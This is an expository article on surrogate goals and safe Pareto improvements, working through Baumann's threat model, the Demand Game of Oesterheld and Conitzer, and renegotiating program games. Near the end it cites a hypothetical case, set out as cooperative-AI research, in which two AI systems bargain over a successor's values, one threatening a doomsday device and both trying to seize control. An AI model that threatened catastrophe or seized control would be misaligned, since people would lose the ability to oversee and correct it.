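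The model's most important omission is probably that it accounts for larger demands but not more frequent threats, because it assumes that a threat is coming anyway. Bob would lose $105 on average to a newcomer like the one with the $300 secret cost, which is more than the best surrogate in the table saves him on a threat he would have faced anyway. If there are many such newcomers, Bob should choose a less attractive surrogate than the model suggests.

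### Uncertainty about how well each threat would work

*Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) considers a threatener who has to estimate how vulnerable the target is. Vulnerability is a single number that can reflect how much the target cares about a goal, how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat, and whether third parties would punish the threatener. The threatener doesn't know the exact number for either goal, but both sides know how uncertain she is. Baumann stresses that this problem is different from private information, and also distinguishes it from the question of whether the surrogate goal is genuine.

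Xi stands for the vulnerability of the initial goal as the threatener estimates it, and Xs for that of the surrogate. Both are random variables, meaning that she assigns probabilities to their possible values. U(x) is how much she gets out of threatening a goal with vulnerability x, and it always rises with x. She threatens the surrogate only if

E[U(Xs)] > E[U(Xi)].

If the threatener knows both vulnerabilities exactly, the surrogate needs to be only slightly more vulnerable than the original goal. If she is uncertain but U is linear, the surrogate's average estimated vulnerability needs to be only slightly higher. Suppose U is not linear and she knows only the original goal's vulnerability exactly, which Baumann finds plausible because people understand ordinary goals better than invented ones. If U is convex, so that each extra bit of vulnerability is worth more to her than the last, uncertainty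 makes the surrogate more appealing. A higher average is then enough to attract her, and sometimes she will accept a lower one. If each extra bit is worth less than the last, uncertainty makes the surrogate less appealing. As long as the surrogate might be less vulnerable than the original goal, there is a U of this shape for which she sticks with the original goal, even if the surrogate's average is higher.

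Baumann works this out for lognormal estimates, in which the logarithm of vulnerability follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. He considers this plausible if vulnerability is the product of many independent factors. For U(x) = xᵃ, where a is positive, she chooses the surrogate if

μs + aσs²/2 > μi + aσi²/2.

He also considers U(x) = 1 − 1/x. This describes a threatener for whom an almost invulnerable target is a disaster and a very vulnerable one is not much better than a moderately vulnerable one. She chooses the surrogate if

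μs − σs²/2 > μi − σi²/2.

Suppose the threatener knows that the original goal has a vulnerability of 100. Her estimate for the surrogate has σs = 1, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the true value is within a factor of 2.7 of her median estimate. The surrogate must exceed the following values before she will switch.

| What she gets from vulnerability x | Median estimate needed | Average estimate needed |
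|---|---|---|
| x² | 37 | 61 |
| x | 61 | 100 |
| √x | 78 | 128 |
| 1 − 1/x | 165 | 272 |

The threatener who dreads an invulnerable target needs an average nearly three times as high as for the original goal. If her uncertainty falls by half, to σs = 0.5, an average of 128 is enough. Baumann concludes that the target may have to make the surrogate much more vulnerable on average, especially when a is close to zero. But with √x the median can stay well below 100. Only the average has to exceed 100, because a lognormal estimate includes a small chance of very large values. How serious a concession this is depends on how the target's losses grow with its vulnerability, which Baumann leaves out for simplicity.

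For the same reason, he does not calculate how much of the benefit survives. It is still fairly clear that the target should make the surrogate just vulnerable enough to satisfy the inequality, since going further only weakens its position. The threatener then always threatens the surrogate, and the target avoids all the harm from executed threats, minus what it loses by being more vulnerable. If the surrogate is even slightly less vulnerable than that, she never threatens it. A target that isn't sure of σs or the shape of U therefore has reason to make the surrogate somewhat more vulnerable than seems necessary. With hidden costs, the switch is gradual, because each further concession wins over a few more threateners.

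Baumann doubts that a target can choose μs and σs freely. The target can probably influence how vulnerable the surrogate appears more easily than how sure the threatener is of her estimate, so it may have to compensate for her uncertainty with a bigger concession. He is also unsure whether real situations involve the kinds of U that make the trade-off severe.

### Ways to reduce the concession

If threateners could inspect an AI agent's goals and test its responses, they could estimate its vulnerability more accurately and would need less of an incentive to use the surrogate. Such tests would not help Bob learn what a smear campaign would do to Alice's reputation. In his original post, Baumann imagines that threateners might tell future targets how best to set up a surrogate goal, presumably in return for making it slightly more attractive to them. But Alice would have a motive to exaggerate,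 because if she convinced Bob that burning money was very costly for her, he would choose a cheaper surrogate.

DiGiovanni makes the surrogate threat slightly cheaper to carry out, to break the tie between the two threats. He expresses this concession as a ratio, the threatener's cost of carrying out a threat against the original goal divided by the cost of carrying out a surrogate threat to which the target is equally likely to concede. He allows a larger ratio when threateners doubt that the target will respond to the surrogate threat as it would to the original, to compensate them for the risk of trying the surrogate. A larger ratio can also make up for hidden costs. In the example with a $20 spread, Bob's best choice is a ratio of 100 to 60, or about 1.7. But a larger ratio also gives a threatener more to gain from making the threat, so the trade-off remains.

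Bob could instead have his agent give in less often to threats against the original goal, as Oesterheld and colleagues suggest for an indifferent threatener. This also works even if Alice has modest hidden costs. If the agent gives in to the advertising threat only 65% of the time, for example, that threat is worth $62.50 to Alice, assuming it carries no hidden costs for her. She will then prefer to threaten to burn money unless doing so would cost her over $41 more than the advertisements. In that case, she goes on threatening advertisements and Bob's average loss rises from $195 to $202.50.

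Bob cannot learn how large the hidden costs are from any of these adjustments. When it is unclear how a surrogate threat should correspond to an ordinary one, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents extract from an agent by using each kind of threat. A developer could use such tests to correct a surrogate that was clearly too weak or too strong, if the threatening agents in the tests faced costs similar to those of real threateners.

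## Instructing representatives so that no principal ends up worse off

To choose a good surrogate goal, Bob must estimate how much Alice would lose from each threat, and he may get this wrong. Oesterheld and Conitzer study a setting in which everybody knows the payoffs, but the principals cannot predict how their representatives will play. Even then, they can sometimes find instructions that are certain to leave no principal worse off.

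### An army or an unarmed leader

The main example is the dispute over the desert. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, took no interest in it until geologists found oil there. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide what to do, and each commission has four options:

- **Invade:** send the army to annex the desert.
- **Defend:** let the other country have the desert, but raise an army to guard existing territory.
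- **Claim:** raise no army and send only the country's leader to demand the desert.
- **Yield:** raise no army and demand nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the Demand Game. Aliceland chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

| | Invade | Defend | Claim | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invade** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Defend** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Claim** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
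| **Yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries invade, they fight a devastating war. A country with an army can overrun one without, which explains the payoffs of 5 and −5. Having an army is better than not having one whatever the other country does, so Invade and Defend strictly dominate Claim and Yield. Competent commissions will therefore raise armies. The four remaining cells, in the top left, form the earlier game of Chicken, with war in place of the crash.

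The four cells in the bottom right contain the same numbers, except that if both countries send their leaders to demand the desert, there is no war and each gets 1 instead of −3. The parliaments would like to move the dispute into these cells without changing who gives way.

They can do so with an instruction in two parts. Each parliament tells its commission to choose only between Claim and Yield, and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then play this game:

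| | Claim | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A parliament could enforce the second part by paying its commission according to this table. The numbers match those in the top left of the original game, so a commission that would have invaded should now send its leader to claim the desert, and one that would have defended should now yield. If both claim, each commission's payoff is as bad as it would have been in a war, but its country gets 1.

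The instruction would not be safe without the second part. If the parliaments only banned armies and let the commissions act on the real payoffs, each commission would do better by claiming than by yielding, whatever the other did. Both would claim, and each country would get 1. If Aliceland would have invaded and Bobbesia would have defended without the ban, Aliceland would have got 2, so the ban would leave Aliceland worse off by 1. A parliament that expected its commission to win the desert would reject the ban.

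The first part is risky for a country that disarms alone, because the other can send its army and get 5. Each instruction therefore takes effect only if the other parliament gives a matching one.

### What makes an improvement safe

Let Γ be the original game, and let u be the function that gives every principal's payoff for each outcome. New instructions tell the representatives to play another game, Γˢ. Each representative may use only the actions that its principal permits, chosen from those it had in Γ, and the principal can have it value the outcomes in any way at all. Π(Γ) stands for the outcome the representatives would reach if their principals told them to play Γ, and Π(Γˢ) for the outcome they would reach in Γˢ. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if, for every principal,

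u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

It is a strict SPI if there is also some chance that at least one principal gets more than before. Both sides of the inequality use u, the principals' real payoffs. The payoffs written into the new instructions matter only because they affect how the representatives play.

The words "with certainty" are needed because the principals cannot work with averages. They delegate because they are unable or unwilling to analyse the game. Oesterheld and Conitzer treat this as Knightian uncertainty, in which people cannot assign probabilities.

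A parliament can still imagine several models of how the commissions think. In one, both invade, while in another, Aliceland invades and Bobbesia defends. An SPI leaves each country at least as well off as the default would under every model the parliaments consider possible, so neither parliament will wish it had kept the default.

The comparison is between what the same representatives would do under two sets of instructions, only one of which they receive. An SPI's worst result doesn't have to be better than the best result of default play. In the Demand Game no instructions could achieve that, since either country might have got 2 by default and no outcome gives 2 to both. But Aliceland needs some reason to believe that if its commission would have won the desert with an army, it will also win it with an unarmed leader.

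### Linking play in two games

An outcome correspondence expresses this kind of belief. It is a rule Φ that assigns each outcome of one game a list of outcomes of another. Oesterheld and Conitzer write Γ ∼Φ Γ′ if the outcome the representatives would reach in Γ′ is certain to be on the list for the outcome they would reach in Γ. This depends on the representatives, so nobody can establish it from the payoff tables alone.

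A shorter list makes a stronger claim. If every list contains all the outcomes of Γ′, the claim is true of any representatives, so it is uninformative. If the list for some outcome is empty, the representatives never reach that outcome in Γ, because no outcome of Γ′ would then be possible. Correspondences can also be reversed and combined. If Φ links Γ to Γ′ and Ψ links Γ′ to a third game, applying Φ and then Ψ links Γ to the third game.

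A correspondence from Γ to Γˢ is Pareto-improving if every outcome on the list for an outcome a is at least as good as a for every principal. The central theorem is that Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if and only if a Pareto-improving correspondence from Γ to Γˢ exists.

Suppose first that there is such a correspondence. Then the outcome the representatives reach in Γˢ is on the list for the outcome they would have reached in Γ, and everything on that list is at least as good for everyone as the Γ outcome. So Γˢ is an SPI.

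Now suppose that Γˢ is an SPI, and let a correspondence map each outcome a of Γ to all the outcomes of Γˢ that are at least as good as a for every principal. This correspondence is Pareto-improving by construction. It also holds for the representatives' play, because the outcome they reach in an SPI is at least as good for every principal as the one they would have reached in Γ, and is therefore one of the outcomes to which the correspondence maps that one.

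The first half of the proof helps the principals find an SPI by splitting the search into two tasks. They have to find a correspondence that they believe holds for their representatives, then compare payoffs to check that no entry on its lists makes anyone worse off. The second half doesn't help with the search, because it builds the lists from an SPI that somebody already has.

If one outcome is at least as good for everybody as every other outcome, the principals can instruct their representatives to bring it about without knowing anything about them. In most games, however, the principals need assumptions about how their representatives play.

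### Two assumptions and a derivation

The first assumption is that representatives never play strictly dominated actions, and that removing such an action from the game does not change how they play the rest of it.

The second is about isomorphic games. Two games are isomorphic if there is a way of pairing their actions so that each player's payoffs in one are a positive multiple of that player's payoffs in the other, plus a constant:

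uᵢ(a) = λᵢ u′ᵢ(Φ(a)) + cᵢ, with λᵢ > 0.

For example, a game with prizes in dollars is isomorphic to the same game with prizes in cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that if two isomorphic games contain no strictly dominated actions, representatives will play them in corresponding ways. If Aliceland's commission would choose a certain action in one game, it will choose the matching action in the other.

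With these two assumptions, the SPI on the Demand Game follows in a few steps.

1. In the original game Γ, Claim and Yield are strictly dominated for both countries. The first assumption allows the parliaments to remove them one at a time, which leaves a game Γ′ in which the only actions are Invade and Defend. The correspondence Φ from Γ to Γ′ matches each of the four armed outcomes with itself and gives the other twelve an empty list.
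2. Γ′ contains no strictly dominated actions, and neither does the game Γˢ that the commissions play under the new instructions. Pairing Invade with Claim and Defend with Yield makes the two tables identical, so the games are isomorphic with λ = 1 and c = 0 for both countries. By the second assumption, the representatives play them in corresponding ways. Call this correspondence Ψ.
3. Applying Φ and then Ψ gives a correspondence from Γ to Γˢ.
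4. This correspondence is Pareto-improving, as the real payoffs in the table below confirm.
5. By the theorem, Γˢ is an SPI on Γ. It is a strict one if there was any chance of war.

| What the commissions would have done | Real payoffs | What they do instead | Payoffs in their instructions | Real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invade, Invade | −3, −3 | Claim, Claim | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Invade, Defend | 2, 0 | Claim, Yield | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
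| Defend, Invade | 0, 2 | Yield, Claim | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Defend, Defend | 1, 1 | Yield, Yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

How much the countries gain depends on how likely war was. If the commissions would have chosen at random as in the symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If both would have invaded, each country's payoff rises from −3 to 1. The parliaments don't have to know or agree on which of these is closer to the truth.

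In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ordering both representatives to cooperate is a simpler SPI that needs only the first assumption. Mutual defection is the only default outcome to improve on, so the strategies don't need to be matched. The isomorphism assumption is needed when the principals don't know what the default outcome would be. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* describes the general aim in such cases as finding commitments that improve the game's payoffs but keep it strategically equivalent to the original.

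### Surrogate goals as safe Pareto improvements

The new instructions make each commission strongly averse to something that does its country no harm, so it resembles an agent with a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni describes the Demand Game as something like a surrogate goal on both sides. But the parliaments remove the harmful option by forbidding their commissions to use armies, whereas Bob cannot forbid Alice to run advertisements. He can only give her an alternative and hope that she prefers it.

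To cover both cases, DiGiovanni uses a broader definition. Let p be a complete description of how all the parties will act, including how each will respond to the others. An SPI is a rule f that turns each p in some set into a new description f(p), under which every party does at least as well as under p. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* likewise defines SPIs as transformations of the players' strategies. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, p consists of the original game and how the representatives play games, and the rule changes only the game.

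For Alice and Bob, the rule is that Bob's agent adopts the surrogate goal and Alice threatens it whenever carrying out that threat would cost her less than carrying out the original one. Suppose Bob breaks the tie between the two threats as before, with a fire that costs Alice $99. Three things could have happened by default, and each has a counterpart:

| By default | With the surrogate goal | Change for Alice | Change for Bob |
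|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | Alice makes no threat | none | none |
| Bob's agent gives in | Bob's agent gives in | none | none |
| Bob's agent refuses and the advertisements run | Bob's agent refuses and Alice burns the money | +$1 | +$300 |

DiGiovanni calls this an approximate SPI, because the cheaper threat might raise Alice's demands very slightly. The first row is also doubtful, because a surrogate goal can attract threats from people whom hidden costs would otherwise have deterred. If Bob cannot rule out such people, the surrogate goal is not an SPI, even if it saves him money on average.

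### How far to trust the assumptions

The assumption about dominated actions is the more conventional of the two, but it requires representatives to do more than avoid those actions. Removing the dominated actions must also leave their choices unchanged. A commission that found invading more attractive because invading beats more alternatives would violate the assumption, since removing Claim and Yield would change its decision.

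The assumption also fails if the representatives can make commitments. Two representatives in the Prisoner's Dilemma might each promise to cooperate if the other makes the same promise. If these promises are binding, both will play Cooperate even though it is strictly dominated, so removing it from the game would change the result. The same can happen if they play repeatedly and can reward each other for past cooperation. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that representatives cannot make credible commitments, appoint representatives of their own or play the game more than once.

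This restriction may be hard to enforce for AI agents. The principals must be able to bind their representatives, but the representatives must be unable to bind themselves or anyone working for them. Yet DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems might make credible commitments by, for example, deploying subagents with instructions that others can check. A representative able to do that might not play the Demand Game as the derivation assumes.

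Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that when representatives play isomorphic games, their play need only follow one of the isomorphisms between them. If it had to follow every isomorphism, anyone who played Rock in Rock–Paper–Scissors would also have to play Paper, because the game is isomorphic to itself when each player swaps Rock for Paper, Paper for Scissors and Scissors for Rock. The principals don't need to know which isomorphism their representatives follow, because if one isomorphism between two games is Pareto-improving, then all of them are.

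The restriction to games without dominated actions prevents a similar contradiction. Suppose two versions of Rock–Paper–Scissors each have an extra option to resign. A player who resigns pays the opponent $10 if the opponent played Rock in the first version, or Paper in the second. Resigning is strictly dominated, so by the first assumption representatives should ignore it and play both versions alike. But the only isomorphism between the complete games pairs Rock with Paper, so if the second assumption applied to these games, representatives who played Rock in one would have to play Paper in the other.

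### A book of recommendations

At least some representatives could satisfy both assumptions, which matters because careless wording can produce contradictions. Oesterheld and Conitzer sketch an example in which each representative owns a book. Each page describes a game without strictly dominated actions and recommends what the book's owner should do in it. Every group of isomorphic games of this kind has exactly one page, so the book may need infinitely many pages. All the representatives' books describe the same games, but their recommendations may differ.

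To play a game, a representative removes the dominated actions, finds the page with an isomorphic game, translates the actions and follows the recommendation. If there is more than one way to translate them, all the representatives use the same fixed rule to choose one. In games such as Rock–Paper–Scissors, where it is bad to be predictable, the printer can choose the recommendations at random.

These representatives satisfy the first assumption because the order in which they remove strictly dominated actions doesn't affect which actions remain, so they reach the same page whether or not someone has already removed one. They satisfy the second because isomorphic games share a page.

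Aliceland and Bobbesia can still go to war. If both commissions' books say to dare on the page for Chicken, both countries will invade. Under the new instructions, the commissions look up the same page and both send their leaders instead. The parliaments never need to see the books. The example shows only that the assumptions are consistent. It gives no evidence that people or AI systems play games this way.

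### When names and circumstances matter

Focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for solutions that stand out, are a problem for the assumption about isomorphic games, because what stands out may depend on the names of the actions or on other features that do not appear in the payoffs.

Suppose Aliceland's army has occupied the desert before, so both commissions expect Aliceland to invade and Bobbesia to defend. Aliceland would get 2 by default. Nobody has ever sent an unarmed leader to claim a desert, so under the new instructions the commissions have no precedent and might both claim it. Aliceland would then get 1, so the new instructions would have made it worse off even though the two payoff tables match perfectly.

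Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that if the context affects the players' decisions, it should be part of the description of the game. Then either the assumption would not apply or the principals would have to translate the context along with the actions. The paper instead assumes that no relevant context exists. This keeps the theorem valid, but anyone who uses it has to check that the new game has the same associations as the old one. In the example, the parliaments could try telling their commissions to treat the old occupation as a precedent for unarmed claims too, but they could not be certain that this would work, as an SPI requires.

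### Stronger and weaker assumptions

One might hope to find more SPIs by also removing weakly dominated actions. An action is weakly dominated if some other action is never worse and is sometimes better. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that an assumption of this kind would contradict itself, because the order of removal can affect the result. A small game illustrates the problem:

| | Left | Right |
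|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If we remove Top first, Right weakly dominates Left, so the column player must choose Right. If we remove Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right, so the column player must choose Left. The two orders of removal therefore can't both be guaranteed to leave play unchanged, because the column player would have to choose Left and Right at the same time.

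Other methods of elimination do not have this problem. For instance, representatives could also ignore any action that does worse than some random mixture of other actions, whatever the opponents do. The order of removal doesn't matter here either.

The two assumptions can also be too weak to prove an obvious improvement. Suppose Aliceland has a second invasion plan that works exactly as well as the first against an opponent with an army. After removing the unarmed options, Aliceland has three actions left and Bobbesia has two. The game with unarmed leaders gives each country only two, so the games are not isomorphic and the derivation fails. Yet the extra plan hardly seems a reason to prefer war. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest also assuming that removing one of two actions with identical payoffs leaves play otherwise unchanged. Both invasion plans then correspond to Claim, and the usual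 SPI can be derived again.

### When only one principal can change its instructions

In the Demand Game, both parliaments change their instructions, but sometimes one principal can achieve an SPI alone, while the other representatives keep all their actions and ordinary goals. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a unilateral SPI.

In a simple example, two robots share a resource. Robot 1 can steal from it or refrain. Robot 2 manages the resource and can control access tightly or leave it open. Robot 1's owner gets the first payoff.

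| | Control | Open |
|---|---|---|
| **Steal** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Stealing strictly dominates refraining for Robot 1, so Robot 2 expects theft and controls access, and the owners get 1 and 2. If Owner 1 visibly forbids Robot 1 to steal, Robot 2 does better by leaving access open, and both owners get 4. This is an SPI, but also an ordinary commitment to a single action, which game theorists have long known how to analyse.

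In the Complicated Temptation Game, each robot must also choose between two projects, a choice that cannot be determined by dominance. The robots usually achieve more if they choose the same project. In the table below, the number after each action is the project.

| | Control 1 | Control 2 | Open 1 | Open 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steal 1** | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Steal 2** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
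| **Refrain 1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 |
| **Refrain 2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |

As before, stealing strictly dominates refraining, and once Robot 1 is sure to steal, controlling access strictly dominates leaving it open. This leaves the four cells in the top left. If the robots agree on a project, Owner 1 does better with Project 2 and Owner 2 does better with Project 1. If they fail to agree, each owner gets 1.

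Owner 1 would like to stop the theft without affecting the dispute over projects, but forbidding theft alone would change how much Robot 1 has at stake in that dispute. When both robots are stealing and controlling, Robot 1 should choose Project 2 if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that Robot 2 will do the same. When both refrain and allow open access, the threshold is 33%. Robot 1 would therefore be somewhat more willing to settle for Project 1, and its owner could end up with 3 instead of 4.

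So Owner 1 also changes what its robot wants. It tells Robot 1 to refrain from theft and to value the outcomes with open access at 2, 1, 1 and 4, as it would have valued the corresponding outcomes with theft and tight control. Robot 2 receives no new instructions. These are the payoffs that the robots now consider:

| | Control 1 | Control 2 | Open 1 | Open 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refrain 1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 5 | 1, 2 |
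| **Refrain 2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |

Robot 2 sees that Robot 1 won't steal, so open access now strictly dominates tight control. The four remaining cells are isomorphic to the four that would have remained by default. Robot 1's payoffs are the same as before, and Robot 2's are all higher by 1. By the two assumptions, the robots choose the same projects as they would have otherwise.

| Projects chosen by Robots 1 and 2 | Owners' payoffs by default | Owners' payoffs with the SPI |
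|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Both owners gain in every case. The example depends on the constant in the definition of isomorphic games because Robot 2's payoffs have shifted. Oesterheld and Conitzer made the assumption only for games with equal payoffs in the conference version of the paper, although they considered the more general form "extremely plausible".

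Only Owner 1 needs to be able to commit. Owner 2 can give its robot ordinary instructions, or choose for itself, without a robot, after seeing what Owner 1 has done.

### Why not take everything?

If Owner 1 is the only one who can commit, it could apparently do even better than with the SPI by ordering its robot to refrain and work on Project 2, whatever happens. Robot 2's best reply is then to leave access open and join Project 2, which gives Owner 1 a payoff of 5. With the SPI, Owner 1 might get only 2 or 3.

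This is how economists usually analyse a player who can commit first, and Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that it is appropriate in many cases. But it assumes that the other side will choose its best response to the commitment. If the robots would have settled on Project 1 by default, Owner 2 would have got 4 and now gets 3. Owner 2 might retaliate by controlling access, which leaves both owners with nothing. If Owner 1 expects to get 3 from the SPI, the outright commitment is worth more only if the chance of retaliation is below 40%. Owner 1 therefore has to estimate how Owner 2 will react before choosing the commitment, and the SPI was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

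Experiments with the Ultimatum Game suggest that the risk is real. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept almost any offer, so the first should keep nearly everything. In practice, people often split the money equally.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest several reasons why the other side might retaliate even at a cost to itself. It may lack the means to set up an SPI but still be able to commit to punishing anyone who uses a commitment to make it worse off. It may have made such a commitment before the dispute began, or be bound by a sense of fairness. It may also expect similar disputes in future and want a reputation for resisting coercion.

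None of these gives Owner 2 a reason to resist the SPI, which leaves Owner 2 better off by exactly 1 whichever projects the robots choose. A reputation for accepting SPIs would even be useful, because it would encourage others to offer them.

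## Why self-interested players would adopt the change

In the Demand Game, a country that disarms alone can be overrun, so each parliament disarms its commission only if the other has given a matching instruction. Economists have known since the 1980s how to write two instructions that depend on each other without being circular.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, the players simultaneously submit computer programs instead of choosing actions. Each program then reads the other's text and picks an action in the original game. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

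The economist Preston McAfee described this program for the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1984:

```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

Two copies of the program can run against each other without looping forever, because each only compares two texts and doesn't have to predict what the other will do. The table uses the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier and adds two simpler programs.

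| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| **Always defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Copy-checker** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit the copy-checker, both cooperate and get 3. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the two programs no longer match, so the other program defects too and the player who switched gets 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable, even though cooperating is a strictly dominated action in the game itself.

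The programs can be contracts or laws instead of software. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest giving human representatives contracts that refer to one another, so that a representative's pay depends on what the other side's contract says. Countries could also pass climate bills that bind them only if other countries' bills meet certain terms.

### Safe improvements as program equilibria

Oesterheld and Conitzer allow these programs one extra command, which tells the representative to play a given game as well as it can. Both parliaments can then submit the following:

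```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    have the commission play the game with unarmed leaders
otherwise:
    invade
```

If Bobbesia submits any other program, it faces an invasion and can get at most 0, by defending. In the game with unarmed leaders it gets 0, 1 or 2, so it cannot gain by switching. The same is true of Aliceland.

They prove that every SPI can occur in a program equilibrium, provided that default play gives each player at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In the Demand Game, it is 0 for each country. An SPI never gives a player less than default play does, so under this condition it also gives them at least their minimax payoff. The others can therefore deter any player from submitting a different program by threatening to hold them to that payoff.

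The equilibrium still holds in the Demand Game, even though war would give each country less than 0, because every outcome with unarmed leaders gives each country at least 0. An SPI that only made war less destructive might not be stable. If it raised the payoff from war to −1, a country that was sure both commissions would invade would do better to submit a program that always defends.

The theorem shows that an SPI would be stable once both parliaments had chosen it, but not that they will choose it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. In the Demand Game, a program that always invades and one that always defends are in equilibrium too, with 2 for the invader and 0 for the defender. Aliceland and Bobbesia would each like to be the invader, so the equilibrium selection problem returns when they choose their programs. Copy-checking is also fragile,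 because if both parliaments want the same SPI but word their programs differently, the texts don't match and both countries invade.

### Players with beliefs about each other's programs

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé ask what players would choose for themselves. Each player assigns probabilities, which can be wrong, to the programs the other side might submit, then chooses the program with the highest average payoff given those beliefs. The paper calls the result a subjective equilibrium.

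Such players can fail to coordinate even though their programs read each other's code. In the paper's Scheduling Game, two AI assistants choose a time for their principals to meet. The principals get 3 and 1 if both assistants choose Slot 1, 1 and 3 if both choose Slot 2, and 1 each if both choose Slot 3. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and each principal gets 0.

Suppose each principal thinks the other will probably submit a program that insists on its owner's favorite slot but yields to a program that never yields. The best reply is then a program that never yields, so both principals submit one and never meet.

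An SPI in this model follows the broader definition given earlier, in which a rule changes how the parties act and leaves none of them worse off. Here the rule has one part for each player, f₁ and f₂, and each part turns any program that player might submit into a new one. For every pair of programs p₁ and p₂:

Uᵢ(f₁(p₁), f₂(p₂)) ≥ Uᵢ(p₁, p₂) for i = 1, 2,

where Uᵢ is player i's payoff when the programs run. For at least one pair, somebody must do strictly better. Each player changes only their own program, and can do so without knowing what the other had planned to submit.

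### A program that renegotiates

The paper builds its SPIs from programs that renegotiate. Each contains a default program, which is whatever its owner would otherwise have submitted, and a list that gives a replacement for every outcome. A replacement can't be worse for either player than the original, and an outcome may be its own replacement. In plain words, the program is:

```
if the other program does not renegotiate:
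    do what my default program would do
otherwise:
    work out what our two default programs would do to each other
    look up the replacement for that outcome in both lists
    if both lists give the same replacement:
        play my part of the replacement
    otherwise:
        play my part of the original outcome
```

In the earlier game of Chicken, each driver gets −3 in a crash and 1 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 2. The drivers, Row and Column, both have default programs that always dare, and both lists replace a crash with both swerving but change nothing else. Row's program detects that Column's renegotiates, calculates that the defaults would lead to a crash, finds the same replacement in both lists and swerves. Column's program does the same, so each driver gets 1 instead of −3.

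| Row's program | Column's program | What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dares, but would replace a crash with both swerving | The same | Both swerve | 1, 1 |
| Dares, but would replace a crash with both swerving | Swerves, with the same list | Column swerves | 2, 0 |
| Dares, but would replace a crash with both swerving | Dares and does not renegotiate | Crash | −3, −3 |
| Dares, but would replace a crash with only Column swerving | Dares, but would replace a crash with both swerving | Crash | −3, −3 |

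Row's willingness to renegotiate doesn't make her program more lenient towards a driver who refuses to renegotiate. The two programs can also differ, as long as each can detect that the other renegotiates and their lists agree on the outcome that comes up.

The replacement can still be a conflict. DiGiovanni's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems bargain over which values to give a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Their renegotiating programs make the same demands, but if these clash, both systems try to seize control and the second doesn't trigger the device.

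### When a player prefers to renegotiate

If both drivers attach the same list to their default programs, neither can end up worse off. But Row has to decide on her own, and she may worry that a visible willingness to compromise will weaken her position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé answer by comparing a renegotiating program with its default against each kind of program that Column might submit:

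- **Column's program doesn't renegotiate.** Row's program does what her default would have done. If Column's program treats her no differently either, her payoff is the same.
- **Column's program renegotiates, but the lists disagree.** Both programs do what the defaults would have done to each other, so again Row loses nothing.
- **Column's program renegotiates and the lists agree.** Row gets a replacement that is at least as good for her as the original.

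Row therefore never does worse by renegotiating, so her average payoff cannot fall, whatever probabilities she assigns to these cases.

For instance, suppose Row thinks there is an 80% chance that Column will swerve, a 15% chance that he will dare but agree that both should swerve if they would otherwise crash, and a 5% chance that he will dare and refuse to renegotiate. Her expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 if her program simply dares, and 0.8 if it swerves. If she adds renegotiation to the daring program, her expected payoff rises to 0.8 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 1.6.

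The argument requires Row to be certain that Column won't punish her for being willing to renegotiate: whenever the two programs fail to renegotiate, his program must respond to hers exactly as it would have responded to her default. Her own default must likewise treat a renegotiating program as it would treat that program's default. Even then, the argument shows only that renegotiating is no worse than not renegotiating. The paper also assumes that players who expect the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate, because it gives them more chances to coordinate.

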